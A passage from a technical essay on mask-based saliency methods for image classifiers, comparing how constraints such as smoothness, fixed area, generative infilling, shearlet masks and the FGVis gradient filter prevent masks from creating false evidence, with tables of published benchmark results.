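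Fixing the mask's area almost rules out faint masks, including the nearly invisible one that made a classifier miss a tabby cat. A smoothness penalty can't do this, because a faint mask can be perfectly smooth. Fong and colleagues present the fixed area mainly as a way to make masks stable and comparable, but this side effect may matter more for preventing adversarial solutions.

They also build smoothness into the mask instead of charging for roughness. The search sets values m̄ on a coarse grid, each value spreads into a soft-edged disc k, and every pixel takes the largest value that reaches it:

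m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v)

Ordinary blurring would average the values and turn a single high one into a faint smudge, but taking the maximum keeps it at 1. Fong and colleagues prove that the mask then never changes more steeply from pixel to pixel than the disc does. In practice they use a softened maximum, which works better with gradient descent. A total variation penalty still allows a sharp line in the mask if the gain in score outweighs it, whereas this limit on steepness rules sharp lines out.

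To choose the area, they compute separate masks for six sizes from 5% to 80% and take the smallest that scores as high as the whole picture. They take this mask to show that no smaller one would do. That holds only among smooth masks, and only if gradient descent found the best mask at each size. In the coin-toss network, 1% of the pixels were enough when the search could choose them freely. Optimizing the mask for each size takes 1,600 steps, compared with 300 for the older method.

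The fixed-area masks did much better in the pointing game. The table gives the percentage of hits for two classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-50, on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of labelled scenes. Grad-CAM and contrastive excitation backprop trace the score back through the network's layers without perturbing the picture.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
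|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE (random masks) | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Fixed-area smooth masks | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

A search that kept drawing marks in the sky would score badly on this test, so the constraints do seem to keep most masks on or near the objects. But the optimised masks beat RISE's random ones by only 0.7 to 2.5 points. On this measure, a search constrained tightly enough to avoid adversarial masks gains little over random masks. An all-or-nothing mask also has no single highest point to score, so Fong and colleagues smoothed the masks further by adding up masks of four sizes and blurring the sum.

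Two of their other checks are less informative about adversarial solutions. When they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the masks changed. This shows that the masks depend on the network, but an adversarial solution would also change, because it exploits particular weights. They also found that for 98.45% of ImageNet images, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones up to the chosen area, and they conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. A free search on the coin-toss network would produce the same pattern, because a larger mask includes more of the lucky pixels.

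The area penalty also works inside a network. Fong and colleagues used it to find the fewest channels at one layer that keep the score high. A channel is one pattern detector's output at all positions. In one example, 25 of 528 channels were enough. Their objective is close to the pruning objective that Khakzar and colleagues reject.

### Plausible replacements

Even when the mask is smooth, the network still receives a picture with a blurred or grey area unlike anything in its training data. Dabkowski and Gal vary the reference image so that a mask can't adapt to one kind of replacement. Half the time they use a heavily blurred copy of the picture, and otherwise they use a random colour with noise added. They report that this greatly improved their masks.

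*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) goes further by filling the removed region with generated content. Its method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability instead of a mask value. At each step, FIDO draws a batch of random all-or-nothing masks from these probabilities, and a generative model fills in the removed pixels to match the remaining ones. The search then adjusts the probabilities according to the classifier's scores. The final probabilities form the map. The classifier never receives a half-blended pixel, and if the generated pixels are good, it receives something close to a natural photograph.

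To compare replacements, they used a test that Dabkowski and Gal had designed with adversarial masks in mind. It takes the tightest rectangle around the region that the map marks, crops the original picture to that rectangle, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. If a is the rectangle's share of the picture and p is the probability the classifier gives the class, then

saliency metric = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

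and lower is better. A crop of a fifth of the picture with p = 0.8 scores about −1.39, while the whole picture with the same p scores 0.22. Cropping discards any pattern that the mask drew, so a mask gets no credit for invented edges. But the rectangle also brings back everything inside it that the mask had removed. The test checks whether the mask is in a useful place, and says nothing about which pixels there mattered.

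Chang and colleagues also measured localisation error, the share of pictures in which the rectangle fails to match a box that people drew around the object. They ran both tests on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet classifier:

| Replacement used by FIDO | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
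| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Weaker generative model (VAE) | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Stronger generative model (CA-GAN) | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The strongest generator gets by far the best score on the saliency metric and the worst localisation. Placing a box in the centre of every picture gives a localisation error of only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps mark small, informative parts, which needn't match a large box around the whole object.

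That is reasonable, but it weakens another of their results. They measured artefacts by the share of the map that lies outside the human-drawn box, and the strongest generator had the smallest share. If the boxes are a poor guide to what the classifier used, this share is a poor measure of artefacts. In one of their examples, the map for a tench marks the net around the fish, which they interpret as relevant context.

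Part of the improvement comes from the random all-or-nothing masks. On 1,000 images, Fong and Vedaldi's search with blur had a saliency metric of 1.097. Random masks with blur lowered it to 0.763, and adding the strong generator lowered it to −0.092. When Chang and colleagues added the generator to the older search without the random masks, the best result was 0.535, and it depended heavily on the threshold for counting a pixel as removed.

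Their deletion searches produced more artefacts than their preservation searches. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because raising the score of any of the 999 other classes lowers the probability of the right one. Wagner and colleagues, by contrast, worry most about the generation search, a form of preservation that starts from a blank image. The findings don't strictly conflict, because the two papers used different starting points and defences. Given both results, it would be unwise to treat either search as safe.

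The other constraints were still necessary with generated content. On finer grids, small artefacts appeared outside the objects even with the strongest generator, so Chang and colleagues kept a 56 by 56 grid and a total variation penalty. Every method they compared, including their own, produced artefacts when the size penalty was low. Their search took about a minute per image on one GPU, and they acknowledge that the result can only be as good as the generator.

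A good generator can paint back what a mask deletes, so the map may leave out parts of the image that the classifier relied on. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) avoids generated content for this reason. Suppose the mask keeps half of a robin and the generator completes the bird. Deleting the other half then incurs no penalty, and the map omits it, although the classifier may have used it in the original picture. The map now depends on what the generator can guess as well as on what the classifier used. Chang and colleagues' measurements show that generators readily restore evidence. After random removals from 1,000 images, the classifier gave the right class a higher probability when a generative model had filled the gaps than when blur, noise or a flat colour had.

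### Networks that draw the masks

Another way to limit the search is to stop searching each picture separately. Dabkowski and Gal argue that a separate search overfits the picture and then needs so much smoothing that the mask becomes blurry. They train a second network, the masking network, which takes a picture and a class and draws the mask in one pass. Its training minimises

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·mean(m) − log f_c(kept part) + λ₃·f_c(removed part)^λ₄

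over 250,000 ImageNet pictures. TV is total variation and mean(m) is the average mask value. The last two terms require the kept part to support the class and the removed part not to.

Some exploits still meet this double requirement. In the coin-toss network, a mask that keeps the lucky pixels leaves out only unlucky ones, so it meets both parts. In the two-pixel network, the mask that keeps only x2 also meets both, because x1 alone scores zero.

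More of the protection probably comes from the masking network, which has to produce masks for new pictures and can't tune each one over hundreds of steps. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the network could in theory still learn adversarial masks, but say this is hard in practice because its structure favours some patterns over others. Still, training on thousands of pictures gives the network many chances to learn a texture that raises the score for "tabby" wherever it appears. Dabkowski and Gal add the random reference images for this reason, and the network produces its masks at a quarter of the picture's resolution in each direction.

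At first, Dabkowski and Gal's masking network masked the main object regardless of which class was requested. They therefore gave it a false class in 30% of the training cases and penalized only the mask's size in those cases, which taught it to return an empty mask. The classifier has no role in those cases, so an empty mask for a false class reflects what the masking network learned from labels and doesn't show that the classifier found no evidence for that class.

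The trained network was fast and accurate by the standards of 2017. It processed more than a hundred pictures per second, and its localisation error for the GoogLeNet classifier was 36.9%, against 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks. Its saliency metric was 0.318, close to the 0.284 for boxes drawn by people. But the masks follow object outlines so neatly that they may partly reflect the masking network's own ability to recognise objects, since it contains a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. A version trained from scratch on tiny photographs also produced masks with recognisable objects, which partly answers this concern. Dabkowski and Gal say that the masking network may have its own biases and that these should be studied.

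A trained explainer can also fail in a way that is harder for a search on a single picture. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train a selector network to pick the important parts of any input. A second network, the predictor, predicts the label from those parts, and the selector learns to help it succeed. Popular methods train the two networks together, and the paper shows that the explanations can then encode the prediction.

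Suppose the task is to distinguish cats from dogs and the selector may keep only one pixel. The selector sees the whole picture, so it can identify the animal first. It then keeps the top left pixel for every cat and the top right pixel for every dog. The predictor trains on these masked pictures and soon learns which position goes with which animal. It is right every time, although the pixel shows only wallpaper. Anyone who judges the explanation by the predictor's accuracy will rate it as perfect.

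Jethani and colleagues expose such codes with a separate evaluation, EVAL-X. Its predictor approximates the true relation between labels and any subset of the input, so it has not adapted to one selector's choices. In the example, a pixel of wallpaper in the top left corner is as common in pictures of cats as in pictures of dogs, so this predictor would be right half the time. The fall in accuracy from 100% to 50% would reveal the code. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains the selector against a predictor of this kind. They report that it did better than existing methods in quantitative tests and in the judgement of radiologists.

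Dabkowski and Gal's classifier stays fixed while the masking network trains, so it can't learn a new code, but the masking network can still use any responses to shapes that the classifier already has. For example, a giraffe-shaped hole in a grey picture might raise the classifier's score for "giraffe" whatever shows through it. EVAL-X would probably detect a code based on position alone, but it tests whether the selected parts predict the label in the data, whereas attribution is meant to identify the parts that the network under study used. A robin's beak would pass EVAL-X's test even if that network had relied only on the breast.

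### Masks over edges and textures

Smooth masks also work poorly where relevant detail overlaps irrelevant background. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth patch over the harp also covers much of the child, so the mask can't show whether the child mattered. Kolek and colleagues therefore drop the smoothness constraint. Their method, ShearletX, applies the mask to a different representation of the picture, and in this example it separated the harp from the child.

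The description comes from the shearlet transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of many small wave-like strips. Each strip has a position, a size and a direction, and a number called a coefficient gives its strength. An edge produces large coefficients for the strips that lie along it. ShearletX has one mask value for each coefficient and solves

maximise (average of f_c(e)) − λ₁·‖m‖₁ − λ₂·‖kept picture‖₁

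Here e is the picture rebuilt from the kept coefficients, with noise in place of the others, and the average is over different draws of the noise. The kept picture is the same reconstruction without the noise, and it is what the user sees. The last term penalizes the kept picture's total brightness, which removes blurry areas that the classifier doesn't need.

Kolek and colleagues prove that such a mask can't create edges. As the strips become finer, the coefficients shrink very quickly where the image is smooth and slowly at an edge. Multiplying the coefficients by numbers between 0 and 1 can't make them shrink more slowly, so no edge appears where the original had none. The proof applies to continuous images, in which the strips can become infinitely fine. The result holds only approximately for digital images, because their strips can't be finer than a pixel.

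The hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appear in the explanation but not in the original image, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. On 500 ImageNet pictures, pixel masks without a smoothness constraint scored extremely high. For a photograph of a barn, the unconstrained mask produced a second, artificial barn. Smooth masks scored close to zero. ShearletX scored somewhat higher than smooth masks, but its worst scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks.

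The hallucination score is the most direct measurement of adversarial solutions in any of these papers, but it covers only invented edges. A mask can also mislead by its choice of which real edges to keep. Since the picture can be rebuilt exactly from its coefficients, there must be at least as many coefficients as pixels, so the search has at least as many free values as it would with an unconstrained pixel mask. It could in principle keep a few lucky edges and drop the rest, as the coin-toss search did with pixels, and still have a hallucination score of zero. The noise makes this harder because the kept edges have to work with many different draws.

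Kolek and colleagues also divide the share of the class probability that a mask retains by the share of the image information it retains. A good explanation should retain much of the probability and little of the information. ShearletX beat smooth masks on all three versions of this ratio. But on the version that measures information by entropy, the unconstrained pixel masks scored highest, and Kolek and colleagues had to disqualify them because of their hallucination scores. Such a ratio will favour adversarial solutions, because they produce a high class probability from little information. ShearletX also takes about five times as long as smooth masks.

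The freedom to choose among real edges matters most in the examples that Kolek and colleagues find hardest to explain. A classifier had labelled a picture of clothes hangers "crab" and a picture of a football "iron". ShearletX returned sparse drawings in which they could make out a crab and an iron, and they conclude that the method exposed what the classifier had detected. They may be right, because the classifier did give those labels. But a search that can keep any of the edges in a picture of hangers, and is rewarded for raising the "crab" score, might assemble a crab even if the classifier had never detected one there. Running the same search for a class the classifier did not predict would show how easily this can happen.

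## Tests that ask for an explanation of an absent class

If a search can create evidence that isn't in the image, as ShearletX may have done with the crab among the clothes hangers, it should also be able to do so for a class that is plainly absent. Nothing in a photograph of a lizard supports the label "limousine", so a sound explainer should return an empty image for that label. If it returns an image that the network classifies as "limousine" with high confidence, the search has almost certainly created the evidence, and it could do the same when explaining "lizard".

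Wagner and colleagues used this test to evaluate their own defence, FGVis (fine-grained visual explanations). FGVis constrains the neurons rather than the mask, so it is the method closest to the suggestion of restricting the network to critical pathways.

### The FGVis rule

The FGVis rule caps each neuron at its response to the original image. Write h(x) for a neuron's activation on the original image and h(e) for its activation on the masked one. The rule is

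0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x) if h(x) ≥ 0

h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0 otherwise

The second line matters only for networks whose activations can be negative. In a ReLU network, a neuron with an activation of 0.7 on the original image may take any value from 0 to 0.7 on the masked image, and a neuron at 0 must stay at 0. The rule applies to every layer except the last, which produces the class scores. If an activation marks a feature at a particular place, the masked image can then contain only features that the original had in that place. Wagner and colleagues also assume, as is common in work on network pruning, that an activation of zero carries the least information.

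They considered adding a penalty for breaking the rule, but that would have introduced another number to tune. Having also rejected a clipping layer, they filtered only the gradients. To learn how to adjust the mask, the search sends an error signal backwards from the class score through each layer to the pixels. If γ̄ is the signal that reaches a neuron from the layers above, FGVis passes on

γ = γ̄ · [h(e) ≤ u] · [h(e) ≥ l]

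where u = max(0, h(x)) and l = min(0, h(x)) are the neuron's limits. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The signal therefore passes unchanged while the neuron is within its limits and stops when the neuron is outside them. In the forward direction, the network computes the score of the masked image exactly as before.

The formula doesn't enforce the rule. A neuron outside its limits passes no signal, so the search gets no guidance towards exploiting it or bringing it back within its limits. A generation search probably breaks the rule from its first step, because the grey reference image will usually activate some neurons that were dead on the photograph. The filter blocks the signal from those neurons, but they still contribute to the score.

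### Limousines and black images

For the main test, Wagner and colleagues took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.995. As a stand-in for an absent class, they targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. If the network predicted that class for the plain grey reference image, they used the second least likely class instead. They ran a generation search with no penalty on mask size, which made it as easy as possible to produce the target.

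A second test replaced the photographs with a single black image and targeted 998 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, leaving out those the network predicts for the black image and for the grey reference image where the search starts. With a grey reference, a mask over a black image can produce any shade between grey and black in each colour channel. The black image contains no object, so the search has to create any evidence for the target class. The table shows how often the search produced that class.

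| Network | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, FGVis | Black image, no filter | Black image, FGVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The unfiltered results are the clearest demonstration in this literature that an unconstrained mask can create evidence for almost any class. With the filter, the search succeeded on two photographs, both with VGG16 and at low confidence. Wagner and colleagues assume that those photographs contained some evidence for the target class.

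One of their examples is a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. The unfiltered search for "limousine" produced an image that VGG16 labelled "limousine" with a probability of 1. Its marks were so faint that the researchers had to multiply the mask by seven to make them visible in print. The filtered search left the picture grey. For the correct class, the filtered search produced a recognisable agama, while the unfiltered search kept far fewer pixels. The researchers suspect that the unfiltered search added artificial structures there too. If so, the fault also affects explanations that people might believe.

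An explainer that never changed the grey starting image would also score 0% and pass this test. The agama example shows that the filter doesn't block everything, but the published table lacks the natural control, a success rate for classes that are present.

The test also provides little evidence about deletion, because an absent class already has a score near zero and there is nothing to delete. Yet Wagner and colleagues prefer the deletion search and use it for most of their other evaluations. The FGVis rule prevents a deletion search from lowering the probability of "tabby" by activating neurons for some other class. But the rule lets any activation fall as far as zero, so the search can still succeed by suppressing neurons.

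### The filter hides misleading masks

In the two-pixel network, the edge detector h2 is dead when both pixels are bright, so both of its limits are zero and FGVis blocks its signal whenever it is active. Suppose a preservation search has reached a point where x1 is at half brightness and x2 is at full brightness. Then h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0.5 and the score is 1.5. The search now needs to know how fast the score would change if it brightened each pixel:

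| Gradient | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | −5 | +7 |
| Filtered by FGVis | +1 | +1 |

The unfiltered search darkens x1 further and ends with x2 alone, which scores 4. The filtered search follows only h1, so it brightens x1 and returns to the full picture, which scores 1. Both pixels then get equal credit.

But the picture with x2 alone still scores 4 and is still the best solution to the objective, so comparing the scores of all four combinations of pixels would find it. The filtered search gives a better explanation because it misses this solution. Holding h2 at zero in the forward pass as well would remove the misleading solution.

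The filtered search can even stop at a misleading mask. Suppose it starts with x1 deleted and x2 at 90% brightness. Then h1 is dead, h2 is active but blocked, and the score is 3.4. Neither neuron passes a signal, so with no penalty on size, the search stays where it is and returns an image that breaks the rule.

Security researchers had met this pattern before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018; David Wagner, not the Jörg Wagner of FGVis) studied nine defences against adversarial examples from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that they deprived the attacker's search of useful gradients but left the network's weaknesses in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

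One of their techniques resembles FGVis but has the opposite purpose. Suppose a defence cleans each image with a function g before the network f classifies it, and g has no usable gradient. The attacker computes f(g(x)) as usual in the forward pass but treats g as the identity function in the backward pass. Because cleaning barely changes an image, the resulting gradient is only slightly wrong, and the attacker can still use it to find adversarial solutions. FGVis also keeps the forward pass exact and alters only the backward pass, but to steer the search away from such solutions.

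Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence works only by obstructing gradients. For instance, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search fails, or an attack doesn't reach 100% success even with unlimited changes to the image. By this standard, a test of FGVis would need a search that doesn't use the filtered gradients. Wagner and colleagues ran such a search, though they didn't present it as a test of FGVis. It optimised the same kind of mask against the same forward network, without filtering the gradients, and succeeded every time. The network that FGVis explains therefore still classifies every limousine this search produced as a limousine.

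The comparison is slightly unfair to FGVis. An attacker can choose another search, but the designer of an explainer also designs the search and only needs it to end at good masks, so hiding the bad solutions from it may be enough. But the 0.0% is then the result of one search, and a different starting point or way of computing gradients could change it. Ordinary mask searches already depend on such choices. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, found that following the ordinary gradient can leave a mask search stuck at a poor solution. They average the gradient over about 20 points between the current mask and the blank one, and report that the search then converges much faster and gives better masks.

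Later work seems to have used the filter without testing it. *HyenaPixel* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, uses FGVis to compare convolutional networks with transformer-based ones, whose masks were smoother and denser. It also adds noise to the input as a further safeguard. The filter may be less effective in transformers because it acts on activation layers, and these networks also pass information through attention, which weights different parts of the input against each other.

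Adding the clipping layer that Wagner and colleagues rejected would give a more decisive test. If an unfiltered search on the clipped network still failed to produce a limousine, missing gradients would be a less likely explanation. This would also come close to testing the 2021 suggestion. Researchers would still need to try random restarts and searches that use no gradients, because clipping also flattens the score wherever a neuron reaches its limit. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, so its defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

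Of the nine defences, the two that didn't obstruct gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples. The better of the two classified 47% of images correctly under attack, while most of the other defences fell below 10%. Adversarial training makes the network itself less sensitive, but it also produces a different network.

### Deletion scores and other checks

Wagner and colleagues also evaluated FGVis with the deletion metric, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. The evaluator ranks the pixels by importance, sets them to grey starting with the most important, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under the curve, so a lower score means the probability fell faster.

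| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 |
| FGVis | 0.0644 | 0.0636 |

Wagner and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from Petsiuk and co-authors. They attribute their large lead to the fine detail of their masks. They may be right, but an adversarial solution could do just as well on the deletion metric, which measures only how fast the score falls. If the full picture scores 1 in the coin-toss network and the map ranks the lucky pixels first, removing 100 of them, 1% of the picture, brings the score to zero. With negative scores counted as zero, the area under the curve is only about 0.005, which is nearly perfect, even though the map marks an arbitrary handful of pixels.

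FGVis also has an advantage on this metric because its deletion search optimises nearly the same quantity. Qi and colleagues make the same observation about Fong and Vedaldi's search. But the metric removes whole pixels in order of rank, while the search chose partial values for each colour channel, so an exploit that depends on a precise blend of colours may not survive.

A method that deliberately uses adversarial perturbations also does well on this metric. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) derives its maps from such perturbations, with a constraint on the network's ReLU layers, and reports a better deletion score than the methods it compares against. Blurring the maps, the usual protection against adversarial masks, worsened the deletion score but improved the insertion score, which measures how fast the class probability rises as the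 top-ranked pixels are restored to a blurred picture.

Using both deletion and insertion, as Qi and colleagues do, is safer than using deletion alone, since a pattern that destroys a prediction may not be able to rebuild it. But a pattern that raises the score under insertion may still have nothing to do with the original image, as the unfiltered search built almost every ImageNet class from a black image. For FGVis, a more useful comparison would have been the deletion score of its own search without the filter, which the published table doesn't include. If that score were equally low, the deletion metric would be unable to detect the problem that the filter addresses.

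Medical images provide a check that doesn't depend on the network's scores. Wagner and colleagues applied FGVis to a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then compared its deletion masks with lesions that four experts had marked in 89 images. The smallest lesions, red small dots, cover only a few pixels. A lesion counted as found if at least half of it overlapped with the proposed region. By this criterion, FGVis found red small dots in 86.0% of the images that contained them, against 50% for an earlier method based on coarse activation maps. This is decent evidence that some of the fine detail is real. But the figure measures only sensitivity, so marks in the wrong places don't lower it, and nobody reported how an unfiltered search would have performed.

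The masks for ResNet-50 show a regular grid, which is fainter but still visible outside the object, and those for VGG16 often mark pixels at the border of the picture. Wagner and colleagues note that earlier researchers had traced such grids in other attribution maps to the structure of the network, and they leave the question to later research. A grid that appears across different photographs is unlikely to come from the photographs themselves, so the filter probably doesn't confine the mask to evidence in the image. The grid may also reflect which pixels ResNet-50 samples most heavily, in which case it would show something true about the network.

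### Soundness as a matter of degree

An all-or-nothing test works for classes as different as limousines and lizards, but networks often give several classes some probability. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) turn the absent-class test into a requirement for every class. They borrow two terms from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove a false one. For an explainer, the statements have the form "the network gives this image label a", and the network's probability for a measures how true each one is.

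Let f be the probability the network gives label a on the original image. To measure how strongly a map supports a, the test keeps the top-ranked pixels, turns the rest grey, and takes g, the average probability of a over every possible number of kept pixels. The map is α-complete if g ≥ α·f and β-sound if g ≤ f/β, with 1 the best value for both. An explainer should therefore produce about as much support for a label as the network gave it. In one example, a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". A map for "desk" with g = 0.65 has a completeness of 0.65/0.67, or about 0.97. A map with g = 0.70 is fully complete, but its soundness is 0.67/0.70, or about 0.96, because it produces more support for "desk" than the original image did.

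The usual evaluations check only completeness, and a mask that contains no information about the network can do well on them. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that a fixed mask over the central half of every picture gets a saliency metric of −0.09, compared with 0.44 for keeping the whole picture (lower is better).

Smooth masks are not always sound. Gupta and colleagues took small photographs of a ship and a bird that a network had classified correctly with at least 99% probability, and searched for masks supporting the wrong labels "cat" and "frog". The network had given each wrong label a probability of at most 0.00001. Even with a total variation penalty, the mask for "cat" on the ship reached g = 0.18, and the mask for "frog" on the bird reached 0.71. For the correct labels, g was 0.94 for "ship" and 0.90 for "bird".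 The explanation of "bird" therefore scores very well on completeness, but the same procedure supports "frog" nearly as strongly. Gupta and colleagues explain that the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal, even though every kept pixel comes from the original photograph.

Their experiments do support the older constraints, however. Total variation penalties and coarse grids both improved soundness, and a theorem shows that the penalty helps even in a simple linear setting. Researchers had often justified these constraints by saying that they make masks look natural. Soundness is a better reason to trust an explanation because it doesn't depend on human taste. Gupta and colleagues' method fills the removed areas with pixels from another, randomly chosen image, and it did well on both measures without losing much on the usual evaluations.

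Soundness can also reveal a misleading mask for the correct class. In the two-pixel network, ranking x2 first gives a score of 4 with one pixel kept and 1 with both, an average of 2.5. If we treat the scores as probabilities, soundness is 1/2.5, or 0.4, which reveals the invented edge. But real probabilities can't exceed 1. If the network was already 99% sure of "robin", an adversarial mask for "robin" can barely raise that probability, and its soundness will look fine. The network is similarly confident about most photographs in these tests, so in practice the evidence has to come from masks for the wrong labels.

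### When the evidence is an absence

The absent-class test assumes that if a class is absent from an image, the image contains no evidence for it that a mask could reveal. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a small network for which this is false. The network classifies images by whether they contain a green pixel. Every image also has 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, so the number of these pixels does not indicate the class. After training, the output for "no green pixel" was positive when green was absent and negative when it was present.

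If an image has a green pixel and the requested class is "no green pixel", masking that pixel produces the requested class. The network classifies the edited image correctly, so the mask isn't adversarial, but an absent-class test would count it as a failure. If the image has no green pixel, the class is present but no pixel contains the evidence for it, so an empty mask would be a fair answer. One existing counterfactual method found the green pixel but couldn't show whether its presence or its absence mattered.

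The FGVis rule has the same problem. A neuron that responds only when green is missing is inactive on an image with a green pixel, and the rule treats any later activation as false evidence. This problem is probably rare for a class like limousine, and Wagner and colleagues avoided the most obvious case by leaving out the class that the network assigns to a plain grey image. The problem may matter more in medicine, where a diagnosis can depend on something missing from a scan.

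### Inputs with known features

With photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels the network used. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) therefore use the network itself to generate the inputs. They start with an image of random noise and optimise a patch within it until the patch raises the score of a chosen class, so they know how the patch affects that score. They can also make the patch a null feature for another class, meaning that adding or removing it does not change that class's score.

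To make a null patch n for class A next to a patch a that supports A, they optimise n to support class B while minimising

(f_A(a and n) − f_A(a))² + (f_A(n) − f_A(noise))²

Here f_A is the score for class A, and the brackets show which patches the noise image contains. The terms penalise any effect of n on A's score, whether or not a is present. A correct explanation of A's score should not mark the null patch.

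They built four tests this way and ran nine attribution methods on them. The null-feature test measures how much attribution falls on the null patch. Another test places patches for two different classes in one image and checks whether the explanation moves from one to the other when the requested class changes. In the single-feature test, the image has a patch for A and nothing for B, and the evaluator requests explanations of both, so B is the absent class. In the saturation test, two patches support the same class and either is enough, so both should get credit. The table shows the scores of three methods. The fixed-area smooth masks are those of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi. IBA is a related method that adds noise to hidden activations and keeps only the information needed for the prediction.

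| Method | Null feature (lower is better) | Two classes (lower is better) | Single feature (lower is better) | Saturation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-area smooth masks | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |

The optimised masks were the best of the nine methods when the requested class had its own patch. Wagner and colleagues had made a similar check by eye on photographs of two unrelated objects, such as an elkhound and a ball, and their masks also separated the objects. But when the image had no patch for the requested class, the fixed-area masks usually marked the other class's patch. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that all removal-based methods may mark the only predictive feature in the input, even if it predicts a different class.

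A simpler explanation for these masks is that their area is fixed, so they can't be empty. FGVis also removes parts of the input, yet it left the picture grey for "limousine", which counts against the broader suggestion. An explainer that can't return an empty result will fail any absent-class test, whether or not it exploits the network.

Removing a null patch, which should have had no effect, still changed the output by about 7% on average, so a small attribution to it may be correct. The inputs, optimised patches on noise, are also very different from photographs. Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution method should identify what contributed to the output for any input. That is fair if the method has to explain the computation on the input it received. But a compact patch on noise suits a smooth mask particularly well, so the masks' low null-feature score is little evidence of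 how they would handle the fine structure of a real photograph.

Neither FGVis nor attribution by critical pathways was among the nine methods tested, although the paper cites the latter and three of its four authors come from the group that proposed it. The same inputs, for which the correct answer is known, could be used to test a mask search on a restricted network. Restriction might help in the single-feature test by removing neurons through which a mask could create false evidence for B. It would probably not help with saturation, because the neurons that respond to both patches are already active on the original image. A mask that keeps one patch and deletes the other therefore needs no new activations, and a search for the smallest sufficient region will still leave one patch out.

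## Which neurons sparse pathways contain

Restricting the network to a pathway can help a mask search only if the pathway contains the neurons that originally produced the network's response. Choosing a pathway is also a search for a mask, with one value per neuron instead of one per pixel, and it can fail in the same way. A small set of neurons may reproduce the response without including those original neurons.

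### Two pathways with the same output

Write a for the activations of all the neurons on an image x, and m for a list of zeros and ones that says which neurons to keep. The pruning objective is then

minimise L(f(x), f(x; m·a)) subject to ‖m‖₀ ≤ κ

Here f(x) is the original response, f(x; m·a) is the response with the discarded neurons set to zero, and L measures the difference between them. The term ‖m‖₀ counts the neurons kept, and κ is the number allowed. As in a preservation search over pixels, the goal is to keep little while holding the score steady. Khakzar and colleagues argue that even a perfect solution may not be a critical pathway, and an example with four neurons shows why.

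Suppose the first layer has two neurons, a1 and a2, both with activation 1. The second layer computes

u = ReLU(a1)

v = ReLU(a1 − a2)

and the output is u + v. On this input a1 and a2 cancel in the sum for v, so v is dead and the whole output of 1 comes from u.

| Neurons kept | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a1, u | 1 | removed | 1 |
| a1, v | removed | 1 | 1 |
| a1, u, v | 1 | 1 | 2 |
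| a1 | removed | removed | 0 |

No single neuron can sustain the output, so a pathway needs at least two. Both {a1, u} and {a1, v} reproduce the response exactly, and they score equally under the pruning objective. But v was dead until pruning removed a2. If v detects stripes, the pathway {a1, v} uses a stripe detector to explain the response to a picture without stripes. A mask search restricted to that pathway would look for pixels that activate v, so the restriction would make the explanation worse.

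Removing neurons from the full network distinguishes the two pathways. Removing u brings the output to zero, while removing v leaves it unchanged.

### Guided routing

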